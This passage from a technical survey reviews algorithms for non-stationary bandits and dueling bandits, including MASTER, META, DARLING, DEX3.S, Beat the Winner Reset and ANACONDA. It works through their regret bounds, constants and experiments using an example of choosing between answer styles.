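*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) gives an explicit schedule for the third step in a modified version called ArmSwitch. In each round, for every bad arm and each size ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the algorithm starts a check with probability ε√(s/(KT)), where s starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each restart. A check for size ε lasts about 1/ε² plays of the arm. The table shows the schedule before any restart, for two styles and 100,000 questions.

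| Improvement ε | Plays per check | Average wait in rounds | Loss while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 894 | 447 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1,789 | 447 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 3,578 | 447 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 7,155 | 447 |

The loss while waiting is √(KT/s) for every size of improvement. The loss from checking is also limited. If the arm is still far behind, the learner can detect this early and end the check, so a check for an improvement of size ε loses at most about 1/ε. All the checks of one size then lose about √(sKT) over the horizon. Leaving out logarithms, the losses from waiting and checking add up to about √(K(S+1)T) after S restarts. The factor s makes checks more frequent each time the learner restarts.

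### MASTER: fresh copies at several time scales

AdSwitch works only for separate arms. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) proposed MASTER, a wrapper that adapts algorithms designed for fixed rewards to changing ones. The base algorithm must produce an optimistic estimate of the best mean reward in each round. In UCB1, this estimate is the highest index.

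While rewards are fixed, the estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the best mean, and on average it exceeds the rewards received by an amount that shrinks like √(K/t). Regret is the gap between the best mean and the estimate plus the gap between the estimate and the rewards. The learner can observe only the second gap. If an abandoned arm improves, the best mean may rise above the estimate without any sign in the rewards received. MASTER therefore keeps starting fresh copies of the algorithm, which would find the improved arm because they have no old rewards and try all arms again.

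It works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. For each power of 2 up to the block length, it cuts the block into intervals of that length and decides at random whether each interval gets a copy. When the base algorithm's regret grows as √t, the probability is the square root of the interval's share of the block. Wei and Luo illustrate this with a block of 16 rounds:

| Length of copy | Intervals | Probability for each | Expected copies | Copies in the illustration |
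|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 5 |

Where several copies overlap, only the shortest one plays and learns, while the others pause. In the illustration, the 16-round copy plays the first round, pauses for eight, then plays three more as if there had been no pause. Short copies have to take priority because they are meant to catch large changes quickly. With these probabilities, the copies of any one length together incur about as much regret as the single longest copy, so the extra copies multiply regret only by the number of lengths, about log₂T. Unlike bandit-over-bandit, MASTER does not try to learn which copy is best.

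Two tests decide when to restart. Write U for the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began.

- Test 1 applies when a copy of length n ends. MASTER restarts if the average reward during the copy's interval was at least U + 9r(n). While rewards are fixed, U should be no lower than the best mean, so a much higher average means that some arm has improved.
- Test 2 applies after every round. MASTER restarts if the estimates since the start of the block, n rounds ago, have exceeded the rewards by at least 3r(n) on average. This catches a favourite that has become worse.

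The margin is

r(n) = 6 (log₂T + 1) × ln(T/δ) × ρ(n)

where ρ(n) is the base algorithm's guaranteed average regret after n rounds, at least 1/√n, and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

With UCB1 as the base algorithm, Wei and Luo's bound is, up to logarithms, the smaller of

√(K(S+1)T) and √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

although MASTER knows neither S nor V. Four sudden changes of 0.3 in the example give 1,000 by the first formula and about 3,300 by the second. If the means drift in every round with V = 1, the first formula exceeds the horizon and the second gives about 3,200. The same wrapper gives a rate of V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for linear bandits, where sliding windows had reached only V^(1/4) T^(3/4).

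### Changes that need no restart

S and V can both be large even if the best arm never changes. ArmSwitch restarts only when it has eliminated every arm, so a change that leaves the best arm in place need not trigger a restart. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound its regret by about √(KT(1 + N)), where N is the number of times the best arm changes. Again, the algorithm does not need to know N.

Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, proved a similar bound independently and went further, because some changes of the best arm are too small or too brief to matter. They say that arm a has significant regret on the rounds from s₁ to s₂ if

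Σₜ [ maxᵢ μₜ(i) − μₜ(a) ] ≥ √(K (s₂ − s₁))

where the sum runs over those rounds. The right-hand side is about what a learner could lose over the same rounds even if the rewards were fixed. A significant shift occurs in the first round by which every arm has had significant regret on some interval since the previous significant shift. The intervals can differ from arm to arm. Until then, at least one arm is safe to keep playing.

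Suppose students normally prefer stepwise answers to brief ones by 0.1, but on the night before an exam they prefer brief ones by 0.1 for 150 questions. A system that keeps giving stepwise answers loses 15 that night. This is below the threshold for two styles and 150 questions, which is √(2 × 149), or about 17, so there is no significant shift, even though the best arm changes twice and S rises by 2. If the new preference lasts, the loss from stepwise answers crosses the threshold after about 200 questions. A significant shift then occurs if brief answers were previously worse for at least that long, because their loss will have already crossed the threshold. Losses from short episodes can also add up. If exam nights come 1,000 questions apart, the total loss from ignoring them crosses the threshold during the eighth.

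Suk and Kpotufe designed the META algorithm to find significant shifts. It eliminates arms as AdSwitch does, but it tests the accumulated difference in reward between two arms rather than whether either arm's mean has changed. If all styles become less helpful by the same amount, their differences stay the same, so that change doesn't trigger a restart. META checks for shifts through "replays", in which it temporarily brings back all the arms. In the u-th round after a restart, it schedules a replay of m rounds with probability 1/√(mu), which gives about 2√(M/m) replays of that length in M rounds. It restarts once it has rejected every arm at least once since the last restart.

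META's regret is at most of order log³T × √(KT), multiplied by the square root of one plus the number of significant shifts. This bound also implies the usual rate for drift. The arm that is best when a significant shift occurs trailed by an average of at least about √(K/n) over some earlier stretch of n rounds, so the means must have moved by at least half that amount since then. Each significant shift therefore uses up part of the variation budget V. If the shifts are evenly spaced, there can be at most about V^(2/3) (T/K)^(1/3) of them, and the bound becomes (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

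The logarithms are large in practice. For 100,000 rounds, log³T is about 1,500, and even with a constant of 1, the bound for two arms and no shifts exceeds T until T reaches about 70 million. Suk and Kpotufe note that a modified threshold reduces the power of the logarithm in the main term from 3 to 3/2. They also assume that the changes do not depend on the learner's choices. They cite Marinov and Zimmert (2021), who showed that a stronger guarantee of this kind, against every sequence of arms, is impossible if the changes can respond to those choices.

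### Why MASTER's tests do not fire

Wei and Luo reported no experiments. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the constants that the rate leaves out. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their averages can never differ by more than 1. Yet for a horizon of 100,000 rounds, the margin in Test 1 is at least

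54 × (log₂T + 1) × ln T / √T ≈ 34

and the margin in Test 2 is at least 11. No change in the rewards, however large, can trigger a restart.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that Test 1 can work only if the horizon is at least 1.24 billion rounds. Test 2 needs about 80 million, because its margin is a third as large and so falls below 1 sooner. This calculation favors MASTER because it uses the smallest ρ(n) that the theory permits and a δ close to 1, which allows the guarantee to fail almost always. With the settings that Wei and Luo give for bandits, a problem with two arms needs at least 143 billion rounds. A service that answers a million questions a day would take almost 400 years to reach that many. If the averages can differ by at most 0.1, as they might for similar answer styles, even the favorable assumptions require 313 billion rounds.

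MASTER's regret bound has the same problem. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that it is always larger than

24 (log₂T + 1) × ln T × √T × (1 + 15 ln T)

which is about 270 million for a horizon of 100,000 rounds, where the regret cannot exceed 100,000. The bound is trivial up to a horizon of about 4 × 10^14. A loose bound does not by itself make an algorithm bad, but tests that never fire do affect how MASTER behaves. It still interrupts its main copy with fresh ones at random times, and pays for them, but it never acts on what they find.

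Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) have since questioned the proof itself in *DARLING*. They object to the step that counts how long MASTER waits for a copy of a given length. This step assumes that, even given that the block is still running, each interval gets a copy with the original probability. But tests can end a block, and their results depend on which copies MASTER has started. The researchers conclude that the probability is wrong and say they know of no way to repair the bound.

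This objection is not conclusive. Whether a block is still running depends on tests in earlier rounds, and therefore on the random draws for copies that started earlier. The draw for a copy that would start now is independent of those earlier draws, so its probability should not change. But the same step also uses the current round's optimistic estimate, which can depend on the new draw, so the proof may still need a correction. For separate arms, the rates without advance knowledge do not depend on this proof, because AdSwitch, ArmSwitch and META have their own. For linear bandits and reinforcement learning, MASTER's rates are less certain.

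### Testing each arm's ratings directly

MASTER checks for violations of a regret guarantee. A more direct approach is to test whether an arm's ratings come from two different distributions, one before a change and one after. When the aim is to signal a change as soon as possible with few false alarms, statisticians call this quickest change detection.

One such method is the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. It splits an arm's ratings since the last restart at every possible point and measures how much better two averages fit the data than one. In the version that Gerogiannis and colleagues used in 2024, the test signals a change if the best split improves the log-likelihood by at least ln(4n^(3/2)/δ), where n is the number of ratings and δ controls false alarms. Suppose users rate brief answers helpful 70 percent of the time for the first 300 ratings and 40 percent of the time after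 that. With δ = 0.01 and ratings that match these percentages exactly, the test signals a change about 110 ratings after the drop. With only 100 ratings before the drop, it would need about 660, because the old average is less certain.

Gerogiannis and colleagues compared three algorithms of this type with MASTER on problems with five arms and horizons of up to 100,000 rounds, averaging over 4,000 runs. One of the three, GLR-klUCB (Besson and colleagues, 2022), combines the GLR test with a variant of UCB and forces some plays of every arm so that the test has data. The other two leave out the forced plays. The comparison also included two algorithms that restart at random, one of which restarts in 5 percent of rounds and the other at a rate tuned to the true frequency of changes.

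In one problem, each change moved the means of a random number of arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In the other, the worst arm overtook the best by 0.005 to 0.05, while the rest stayed the same. The table shows how many changes the algorithms declared on average when the true changes were evenly spaced over 100,000 rounds.

| True changes | MASTER | GLR-klUCB, larger changes | GLR-klUCB, small leads |
|---|---|---|---|
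| 3,163 | 0 | 98 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 137 | 84 |
| 317 | 0 | 120 | 51 |
| 101 | 0 | 69 | 22 |
| 32 | 0 | 27 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The counts include any false alarms, so they don't measure accuracy. GLR-klUCB declared most of the larger changes when changes were rare, but it declared few of the small ones, and hardly any when changes came every 32 rounds. Missing a change need not add much regret if the new best arm leads by only a few hundredths.

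The regret results are consistent with the claim that MASTER restarts only at random. When the changes were larger, its regret was close to that of restarting in 5 percent of rounds and consistently above that of the tuned random restarts. With small leads, every other method did better than MASTER, though the 5 percent restarts did so only when changes were frequent. The three methods with change detectors did best overall. These results are for MASTER's published margins, so they don't show how it would perform with margins small enough to be crossed.

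Surprisingly, the two detectors without forced plays did better than GLR-klUCB. Forced plays matter most when one clearly inferior arm improves and nothing else changes, and neither problem isolates that case. Larger changes often affected several arms, including the one in use, and when the best arm's lead is small, UCB keeps trying all the arms even without forced plays. The results therefore do not refute the argument for checking bad arms.

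### Detection-augmented learning and what it assumes

In 2025 the same research group turned this approach into wrappers, including one called DAL, that add a change detector to an existing bandit algorithm. The DARLING paper reports that methods of this type, though designed for sudden changes, have also outperformed methods tuned for gradual drift. DARLING extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where each action also affects the learner's next situation. In a conversation of several turns, for example, the first answer affects the next question. Each conversation is an episode, and T is the number of episodes.

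DARLING separates detection from learning. At regular intervals, it runs a probing episode with random actions and uses the results only to test for changes. It keeps separate records of the rewards and next states for each combination of state, action and step. If any record shows a change, DARLING discards all of them and restarts the learning algorithm. For problems with a finite number of states, its regret bound grows as √(ST), up to logarithmic factors, and matches a lower bound in the same paper.

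The experiments covered ten benchmarks of 50,000 episodes each, with sudden changes in some runs and gradual drift in others. In the setting with the most frequent sudden changes, there were about 659 per run on average. DARLING collected more reward than every alternative, including MASTER, whose tests would take more than 10^19 episodes to trigger in problems with a finite number of states.

It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from detecting changes. DARLING states that the experiments used the probing rate from its theorems. For a problem with 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, that rate is one probing episode in 828 before the first restart, or about 60 in the whole run. Those episodes yield about 1,200 rewards, spread across 4,000 separate records. Even if a reward switched from always 0 to always 1, DARLING's test would need at least 14 observations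 in one record to signal the change. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the underlying learning algorithms, which differed between the methods.

DARLING does not need to know the number, times or sizes of the changes, but its guarantee assumes that they are far enough apart for it to detect one and then collect enough new data to recognise the next. The guarantee also assumes that random probing reaches every state with some minimum probability. Most of the experiments violated these assumptions, so the theorem does not cover the good results there. Gerogiannis and colleagues had themselves called the spacing assumption difficult to ensure over long horizons in their 2024 paper.

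The required spacing between changes depends on their size. In the GLR example, the test needed 300 ratings of brief answers before the change and 110 after it. If the system gives brief answers only in probes, probes one question in 20, and splits the probes equally between brief and stepwise answers, it gets one rating of a brief answer per 40 questions. Its users' tastes would then have to stay fixed for 12,000 questions before the change and 4,400 after it. A change half as large requires roughly four times as many ratings. The bounds for AdSwitch, ArmSwitch and META don't assume any minimum spacing, because these algorithms check for changes of each size separately and the bounds include the regret from any delay in detection.

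## First algorithms for changing pairwise preferences, 2021 to 2022

All the methods described so far learn from a rating of each arm. When users only say which of two answers they prefer, the learner has no such rating, and how often a style wins depends on its opponents as well as on users' tastes. Saha and Gupta adapted EXP3.S to this problem in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021). Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier instead built three methods that reset themselves, in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022). According to Kleine Buening and Saha, these two papers were the only earlier work on the problem.

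### Strong and weak regret

In round t, users' preferences form a matrix Pₜ. The learner picks arms aₜ and bₜ and sees only whether aₜ beats bₜ, which happens with probability Pₜ(aₜ, bₜ). The matrix may change between rounds, and S and V measure its changes as before.

Suppose every matrix has a Condorcet winner, so that an arm's loss is again the winner's probability of beating it, minus one half. There are two ways to combine the losses of the two chosen arms:

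- Strong regret takes their average, like the dynamic regret for duels introduced earlier.
- Weak regret takes the smaller of the two, so it is zero whenever the duel includes the winner.

If brief answers beat stepwise ones with probability 0.6 and chatty ones with probability 0.7, a duel between stepwise and chatty has a strong regret of 0.15 and a weak regret of 0.1. A duel between brief and chatty has a strong regret of 0.1 and a weak regret of 0.

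Weak regret makes sense if the worse option does no harm, for example because the user glances at both answers and uses the better one. The learner can then pair the style it ranks first with any other and keep learning without incurring regret, as long as the first style is in fact the best. With only two styles, it can play both in every round and never incur weak regret. Strong regret fits better if reading a poor answer wastes the user's time.

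Kolpaczki and colleagues state their bounds for stricter, binary versions of regret, which count any round with positive regret as 1. Binary weak regret is the number of duels that don't include the Condorcet winner.

### Splitting a duel between two players

Saha and Gupta imagine two players who each choose one arm. The player whose arm wins gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Ailon and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2014 under the name sparring, but gave no regret guarantee for the EXP3 version.

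Compare both players with some benchmark arm j. If the first had played j against b instead of a, and the second had played j against a instead of b, their expected rewards would have been higher by

first player: Pₜ(j, b) − Pₜ(a, b)

second player: Pₜ(j, a) − Pₜ(b, a)

Since Pₜ(a, b) and Pₜ(b, a) add up to 1, the average of these two regrets is

½ [ Pₜ(j, a) + Pₜ(j, b) − 1 ]

which is the strong regret of the round if j is the Condorcet winner. An algorithm that keeps both players' regrets low therefore keeps the regret of the duel low.

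The two parts can offset each other, as in the matrix from the start of the report, where brief beats both other styles with probability 0.51 and stepwise always beats chatty. In a duel between stepwise and chatty, the player with stepwise gets 1 and would have got 0.51 with brief, so its regret is −0.49. The player with chatty gets 0 and would have got 0.51 with brief, so its regret is 0.51. The average, 0.01, is the strong regret of that duel.

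Each player now faces an ordinary bandit with K arms, in which the reward of an arm is its chance of beating whatever the opponent plays. These rewards change when users' tastes change and when the opponent switches arms, which may happen in any round. The guarantees of discounted and sliding-window UCB don't cover this case, because they assume that rewards vary randomly around means that don't depend on the players' choices. The EXP3 family doesn't need this assumption, so Saha and Gupta gave each player a copy of EXP3.

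### DEX3.S and its tuning

Their algorithm for changing preferences, DEX3.S, works as follows:

1. Each player draws an arm as in EXP3, with a share ε of the probability spread evenly over all arms.
2. The two arms duel, and each player records a reward x of 1 or 0.
3. Each player estimates the reward of every arm i. The estimate is (x + β)/pᵢ for the arm it played and β/pᵢ for the others, where pᵢ is the probability with which it draws arm i.
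4. Each player multiplies every weight by exp(η × estimate), then adds a share e/T of the old total weight to each, as in EXP3.S.

The constant β gives a bonus to arms that a player rarely draws. It makes the regret bound hold with high probability and not only on average. The settings for a known number of changes are

η = β = √( (S+1) / (KT) ) and ε = 2ηK

(In Saha and Gupta's theorem, S is the number of stretches between changes, which is S + 1 in this report's notation.) Strong regret is then at most of order √(K(S+1)T) × ln(KT). For three styles, 100,000 questions and four changes, each player draws at random 2.4 percent of the time. The square root is about 1,200, and multiplying it by the logarithm gives about 15,000, even if the constant is 1. The largest possible strong regret is 50,000.

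If the learner doesn't know S, it uses the setting for no changes, and the bound grows in proportion to S + 1 instead of √(S + 1). In the example, this makes the bound 2.2 times as large.

The theorem holds for any sequence of benchmark arms and counts only changes of benchmark. If the benchmark is the current Condorcet winner, preference changes that leave the winner in place don't count. Kleine Buening and Saha later criticised S for including changes between inferior arms, but this bound already allows a smaller count if the learner knows that count.

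For gradual drift, Saha and Gupta set

η = β = V^(1/3) / (4 K^(2/3) T^(1/3))

and state a rate of (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), again with a logarithm. Both rates are the same as for numerical rewards, although a duel yields only one win or loss for two arms.

They also proved matching lower bounds for three or more arms. Their hard problem resembles that of Besbes and colleagues. The adversary draws a new Condorcet winner at random for each stretch, and the winner beats every other arm with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is now a small margin. One fixed arm always beats every arm except the winner by the same margin, and the remaining arms are tied with each other. The adversary can choose ε to force regret of order √(K(S+1)T), or spread a variation budget over many small changes to force regret of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

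### A gap in the drift bound

Saha and Gupta state the drift bound for any sequence of benchmark arms, but it can't hold for all of them. Suppose brief always beats stepwise, stepwise always beats chatty and chatty always beats brief. These preferences never change, so they satisfy any drift budget. But whichever pair the learner chooses, some style has an average advantage of at least 1/4 over the two chosen styles. If the benchmark uses that style in each round, regret is at least T/4.

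The proof borrows a step from Rexp3: within a block, one representative arm does nearly as well as the best arm of each round. This holds for rewards, but in duels the current winner may beat some third arm by much more than the representative does.

If every round has a Condorcet winner, a different argument gives the same growth in T and V, with up to K times as much regret. Let v be the variation within a block. An arm that is the Condorcet winner at some time in the block never loses to another arm by more than v during the block, so the learner's regret against it is at least −v in every round. The block's dynamic regret is therefore at most the sum of the static regrets against each arm that is the Condorcet winner at some time in the block, plus v per round for each of these arms, of which there are at most K.

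Under the Borda criterion, a player has to estimate how its arm would do against every opponent. To do this, it divides each result by the probabilities of choosing each of the two arms, which makes the estimates noisier. Saha and Gupta's bound for this version has a term that grows as T^(5/6), much faster than the T^(2/3) known for a fixed Borda benchmark.

### What the simulations tested

Saha and Gupta ran DEX3.S with ten arms and horizons of up to a million rounds, averaging over 10 runs. For sudden changes, they drew the first preference matrix at random and shifted its entries every T/9 rounds by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05. Regret grew about as fast as √T. For long horizons, DEX3.S did slightly better than two algorithms without forgetting, DEX3.P (the same method without weight sharing) and REX3 (an earlier version of EXP3 for duels). A small advantage is not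 surprising, because shifts this small will often leave the best arm in place.

Under gradual drift, DEX3.S and REX3 had similar regret, which grew roughly as T^(2/3) in the plots. This test provides little evidence about how well they track a Condorcet winner, because the initial matrices were random and only about 2 percent of random matrices with ten arms have one.

### Beat the Winner Reset

Kolpaczki and colleagues' simplest method is for weak regret. It resembles a playground game in which the winner stays on:

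1. Pick one arm at random as the incumbent and put the others in a queue.
2. Play the incumbent against the first arm in the queue until one of them has won ℓ duels. Call this a match.
3. The winner becomes or remains the incumbent, and the loser goes to the back of the queue.
4. Start the next match with both win counts at zero.

The required number of wins depends on c, which is 1 for a new incumbent and rises by 1 each time it wins a match:

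ℓ = (1/(4Δ²)) × ln(c(c+1)e²) − 1/2, rounded up

where Δ is the smallest margin by which any Condorcet winner beats any other arm. For Δ = 0.1, a new incumbent's first match goes to 67 wins, its tenth to 168 and its hundredth to 281. Longer matches protect a good incumbent from losing by bad luck. The formula limits the chance that the Condorcet winner, once it is a new incumbent, ever loses a match to 1/e, or about 37 percent, while preferences stay the same.

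An earlier algorithm, Beat the Winner, makes each match longer than the last, whoever wins, so after many matches it needs a very long one to replace an outdated incumbent. Beat the Winner Reset returns to short matches when the incumbent loses, and the match length grows only logarithmically even for a long-standing incumbent.

If preferences never change, its expected binary weak regret is at most 20K ln K / Δ², however long the horizon. With S changes, the published version, by Kolpaczki, Hüllermeier and Bengs, in *Piecewise-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, gives a bound of

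22 K (S+1) ln(K+T) / Δ²

For three styles, four changes and Δ = 0.1, this bound exceeds T until the horizon reaches about 430,000 rounds. It still grows only logarithmically with T, which Garivier and Moulines's lower bound rules out for numerical rewards. That lower bound relies on the regret from trying inferior arms, but under weak regret those trials add no regret while the incumbent is the Condorcet winner.

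However, the bound becomes useless when Δ is small. Kolpaczki and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over all problems with three or more arms, binary weak regret must still grow as √(K(S+1)T).

The algorithm doesn't need to know S or T, so it avoids Kleine Buening and Saha's criticism that the early methods must know the amount of change in advance. But setting the match length requires knowing Δ, which, according to the published version, is unknown in practice.

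### Detection windows for pairs

Their other two methods are wrappers for any dueling algorithm designed for fixed preferences. One of them, Monitored Dueling Bandits (MDB), is for strong regret. It reserves a share of the rounds for playing all K(K−1)/2 pairs in turn. For each pair, it keeps the last w results from these rounds and compares the number of wins in the older and newer halves. If the two counts differ by more than a threshold for any pair, MDB discards all its data and restarts the base algorithm.

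The settings depend on T, S and D, where D is the smallest change the method must detect, measured by the entry that changes most. Consider three styles, 100,000 questions and four evenly spaced changes with D = 0.3. The formulas give a window of 1,460 results per pair, and MDB restarts when the two halves of a window differ by more than 109 wins. About one duel in five is a check, so the three windows take 21,900 rounds to fill. The theorem requires preferences to stay fixed for twice that long, but here they change every 20,000 rounds. With four evenly spaced changes, the horizon would have to be about 600,000 rounds for the theorem to apply.

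When it applies, the extra strong regret from checks and delays is of order K√((S+1)T)/D, up to a logarithmic factor. The total also includes the regret the base algorithm would have if it were restarted at every breakpoint. The factor is K, rather than the √K in the lower bound, because of the number of pairs that MDB has to monitor.

DETECT uses the same kind of window for weak regret, but fewer of them. It first runs the base algorithm for a fixed number of rounds to identify the likely Condorcet winner. It then plays that arm against each of the others in turn, with one window for each of these K − 1 pairs, until a window detects a change. If the arm is the true Condorcet winner, these comparisons incur no weak regret until preferences change. DETECT doesn't need to monitor the remaining pairs because a new Condorcet winner must beat the old one, so at least one of the old winner's own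 probabilities must have changed.

For the same example, each window holds 4,094 results, and the two take 8,188 rounds to fill. The theorem requires stretches of at least 12,282 rounds plus the initial run of the base algorithm, so stretches of 20,000 can be long enough. DETECT needs T and D but not S, and D now depends only on changes in the current winner's own probabilities. Its extra regret is of order K(S+1) ln T / D² if the base algorithm almost always identifies the winner. If the base algorithm picks the wrong arm, DETECT may keep playing that arm until the next change.

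### Large changes and a wrong guess of the gap

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested the methods on 500 random problems per setting, mostly with 5 or 10 arms and up to a million rounds. The changes were evenly spaced, and each one changed the Condorcet winner. In most tests Δ was 0.1 and D was 0.6.

Beat the Winner Reset and DETECT both had less weak regret than Beat the Winner, whose losses grew with each change. In the tests of strong regret, MDB did better than both DEX3.S and its own base algorithm run without restarts. This held even in a test with 19 changes in a million rounds. Preferences in that test stayed fixed for 50,000 rounds at a time, while the theorem requires about 64,000 by MDB's formulas.

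These tests favour detection because the changes are large and the methods received the true values of Δ and D. A change of 0.6 can turn an arm that wins 90 percent of its duels into one that wins 30 percent. In the published version, the regret of MDB and DETECT fell as D increased, so smaller changes would have narrowed their lead.

The published version also tests Beat the Winner Reset when it is given the wrong value of the gap Δ. The true gap and the estimate each ranged from 0.025 to 0.25. For every true gap tested, estimates of 0.05 and 0.075 gave clearly less regret than Beat the Winner, which needs no estimate. Regret was lowest when the estimate was slightly above the true gap. A rough guess may therefore be enough in practice, although the theorem covers only estimates no higher than the true gap.

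### How quickly the methods forget

The table uses S for the number of changes throughout and leaves out constants.

| Method | When it drops old results | Must know | Regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX3.S | Never, but it limits how far a weight can fall | T, and S or V | Strong | √(K(S+1)T) ln(KT), or about (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Beat the Winner Reset | After every match | Δ | Weak | K(S+1) ln(K+T) / Δ² |
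| MDB | When any pair's window signals a change | T, S and D | Strong | K√((S+1)T) / D with a logarithm, plus the base algorithm's regret |
| DETECT | When a window of the likely winner signals a change | T and D | Weak | K(S+1) ln T / D², plus the base algorithm's regret |

Suppose, in the example with three styles, whichever style is currently best beats each of the other two with probability 0.65, so Δ = 0.15 and D = 0.3. After 20,000 rounds without a change, Beat the Winner Reset would be playing matches to about 130 wins. A new best style would need about 200 duels to win such a match and might first have to wait for one other match to end, so the whole adjustment would take a few hundred duels. DETECT can take about 4,100 rounds to detect the change with high probability, and MDB can take almost 11,000 according to its formulas.

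DEX3.S adjusts gradually. With η = 0.004 and ignoring the bonus, if one style wins 20 percentage points more often than another, its relative weight grows by a factor of e about every 1,200 rounds. The better style may need several such increases before the algorithm chooses it most of the time. But DEX3.S does not require a minimum gap, size of change or time between changes. The faster methods have guarantees that depend on how clear the preferences or the changes are, and two of them count only weak regret.

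### Putting a window into a UCB algorithm for duels

None of these methods is a dueling version of discounted or sliding-window UCB, and there seems to be no published analysis of one for K separate arms. Kolpaczki and colleagues name both as standard ways to forget old numerical rewards but list no version for duels. The closest work addresses other problems. *Cascading Non-Stationary Bandits* analyses both algorithms for ranked lists, where the user clicks on the first attractive item. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Non-stationary Dueling Bandits for Online Learning to Rank*, combine several gradient-descent learners with different step sizes. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) applies discounted regression to preference feedback, but in a linear bandit and without UCB over pairs.

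It is easy to see what such an algorithm could look like. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) introduced RUCB, which applies UCB to duels with fixed preferences and has regret of order log T. For each ordered pair, it computes an upper bound on the probability that arm i beats arm j. A windowed version would use only results from the last τ rounds:

U(i, j) = (share of recent duels with j that i won) + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / nᵢⱼ)

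where nᵢⱼ is the number of duels between i and j in the window. An arm's bound against itself is 1/2, and a pair with no recent duels gets a bound of 1. The learner then takes two steps:

1. It picks as champion any arm whose upper bound against every other arm is at least 1/2, or a random arm if there is none.
2. It picks as challenger the arm with the highest upper bound against the champion. This can be the champion itself.

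Suppose τ = 2,000, ξ = 0.6 and the window contains these duels, while in the other 1,100 rounds the learner played a style against itself:

| Pair | Duels | Share won by the first | Upper bound, first | Upper bound, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and stepwise | 600 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Brief and chatty | 200 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Stepwise and chatty | 100 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Stepwise is the champion because brief's upper bound against stepwise is below 1/2, as is chatty's against brief. The challenger is chatty, which has the highest upper bound against stepwise, at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for brief and 0.50 for stepwise itself. If brief had won 60 percent of 6,000 duels with stepwise over 20,000 rounds, the upper bound for stepwise against brief would be only 0.43 using the full history. The learner would then still rule out stepwise, even though users now prefer it.

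A discounted version would instead multiply all win counts by γ in every round.

This is only an illustration, and neither version has a regret guarantee. The learner also has to estimate many more quantities from each window than it would with ratings. Ten arms form 45 pairs, so a window of 2,000 rounds holds at most about 44 duels per pair if the learner spreads them evenly. The allowance is then 0.32, so an arm that lost 80 percent of its recent duels with a rival would still have an upper bound above 1/2. Duels of the champion against itself leave even less data to work with, because they push informative results out of the window.

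## Which preference changes can be tracked without knowing how many there are, 2022 to 2025

In the example by Kleine Buening and Saha from the first section, two losing arms keep swapping places while the winner stays the same. With the answer styles, the preferences are:

| Chance that the row style beats the column style | Brief | Stepwise | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
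| Stepwise | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1, then 0 |
| Chatty | 0.45 | 0, then 1 | 0.50 |

If the two losing styles swap places every 1,000 questions, the matrix changes 99 times over 100,000 questions. Each change moves an entry by 1, so S and V are both 99. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rate is about 5,500 for a learner that knows S and 14,400 for one that knows V. Yet a learner that never played the brief style would lose only 0.05 per question, or 5,000 in total. MDB, the method of Kolpaczki and colleagues, monitors every pair and can discard all its data after a swap.

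Nothing needs relearning here because the arm "brief" remains the Condorcet winner. The √(KT) bound that Akash and colleagues give for a fixed winner, including its constants, is about 2,200 in this case, and their algorithm does not restart. It is hard to ignore such changes and still notice when the winner changes.

Kleine Buening and Saha therefore count only how many times the Condorcet winner changes (N). They also replace V with the winner variation, which adds up only the changes in the current winner's own win probabilities. Both N and the winner variation are zero in the example. Their algorithm, ANACONDA, does not require N in advance, unlike Saha and Gupta's DEX3.S.

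### How ANACONDA finds a new winner

ANACONDA works as follows:

1. Put all arms in a "good" set and begin an episode.
2. In each round, draw both arms of the duel at random from the arms in play.
3. Eliminate an arm once the results over some past stretch show that a rival beats it.
4. At random times, bring all arms back for a replay of 2, 4, 8 or more rounds, on the same schedule as META.
5. When the good set is empty, discard all results and begin a new episode.

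The learner measures how far arm i leads arm j by adding up a score over rounds. With three arms, each ordered pair comes up in one round out of nine. The score is 9 − 1/2 if the learner draws the pair (i, j) and i wins, and −1/2 in every other round. If i wins 55 percent of these duels, the average score is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, which is the true lead.

Replays handle the case where an eliminated arm has since become the winner. While that arm is out of play, the learner cannot see how badly the remaining arms would do against it. A replay that starts after the change brings it back and, with high probability, keeps it while it remains the winner, because no other arm beats it. The learner can then compare the other arms with it directly and eliminate those that lose. The learner avoids needless restarts for the same reason. In the example, stepwise and chatty may be in or out of play, but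 brief stays in the good set, so the episode continues.

With ratings, an arm can be compared with the best one indirectly, through a reliable third arm. If the reliable arm trails the best by 0.1 and leads another arm by 0.2, that other arm trails the best by 0.3. Leads in win probability need not add up like this, so ANACONDA has to include the winner itself among the arms it compares.

Its regret is at most of order

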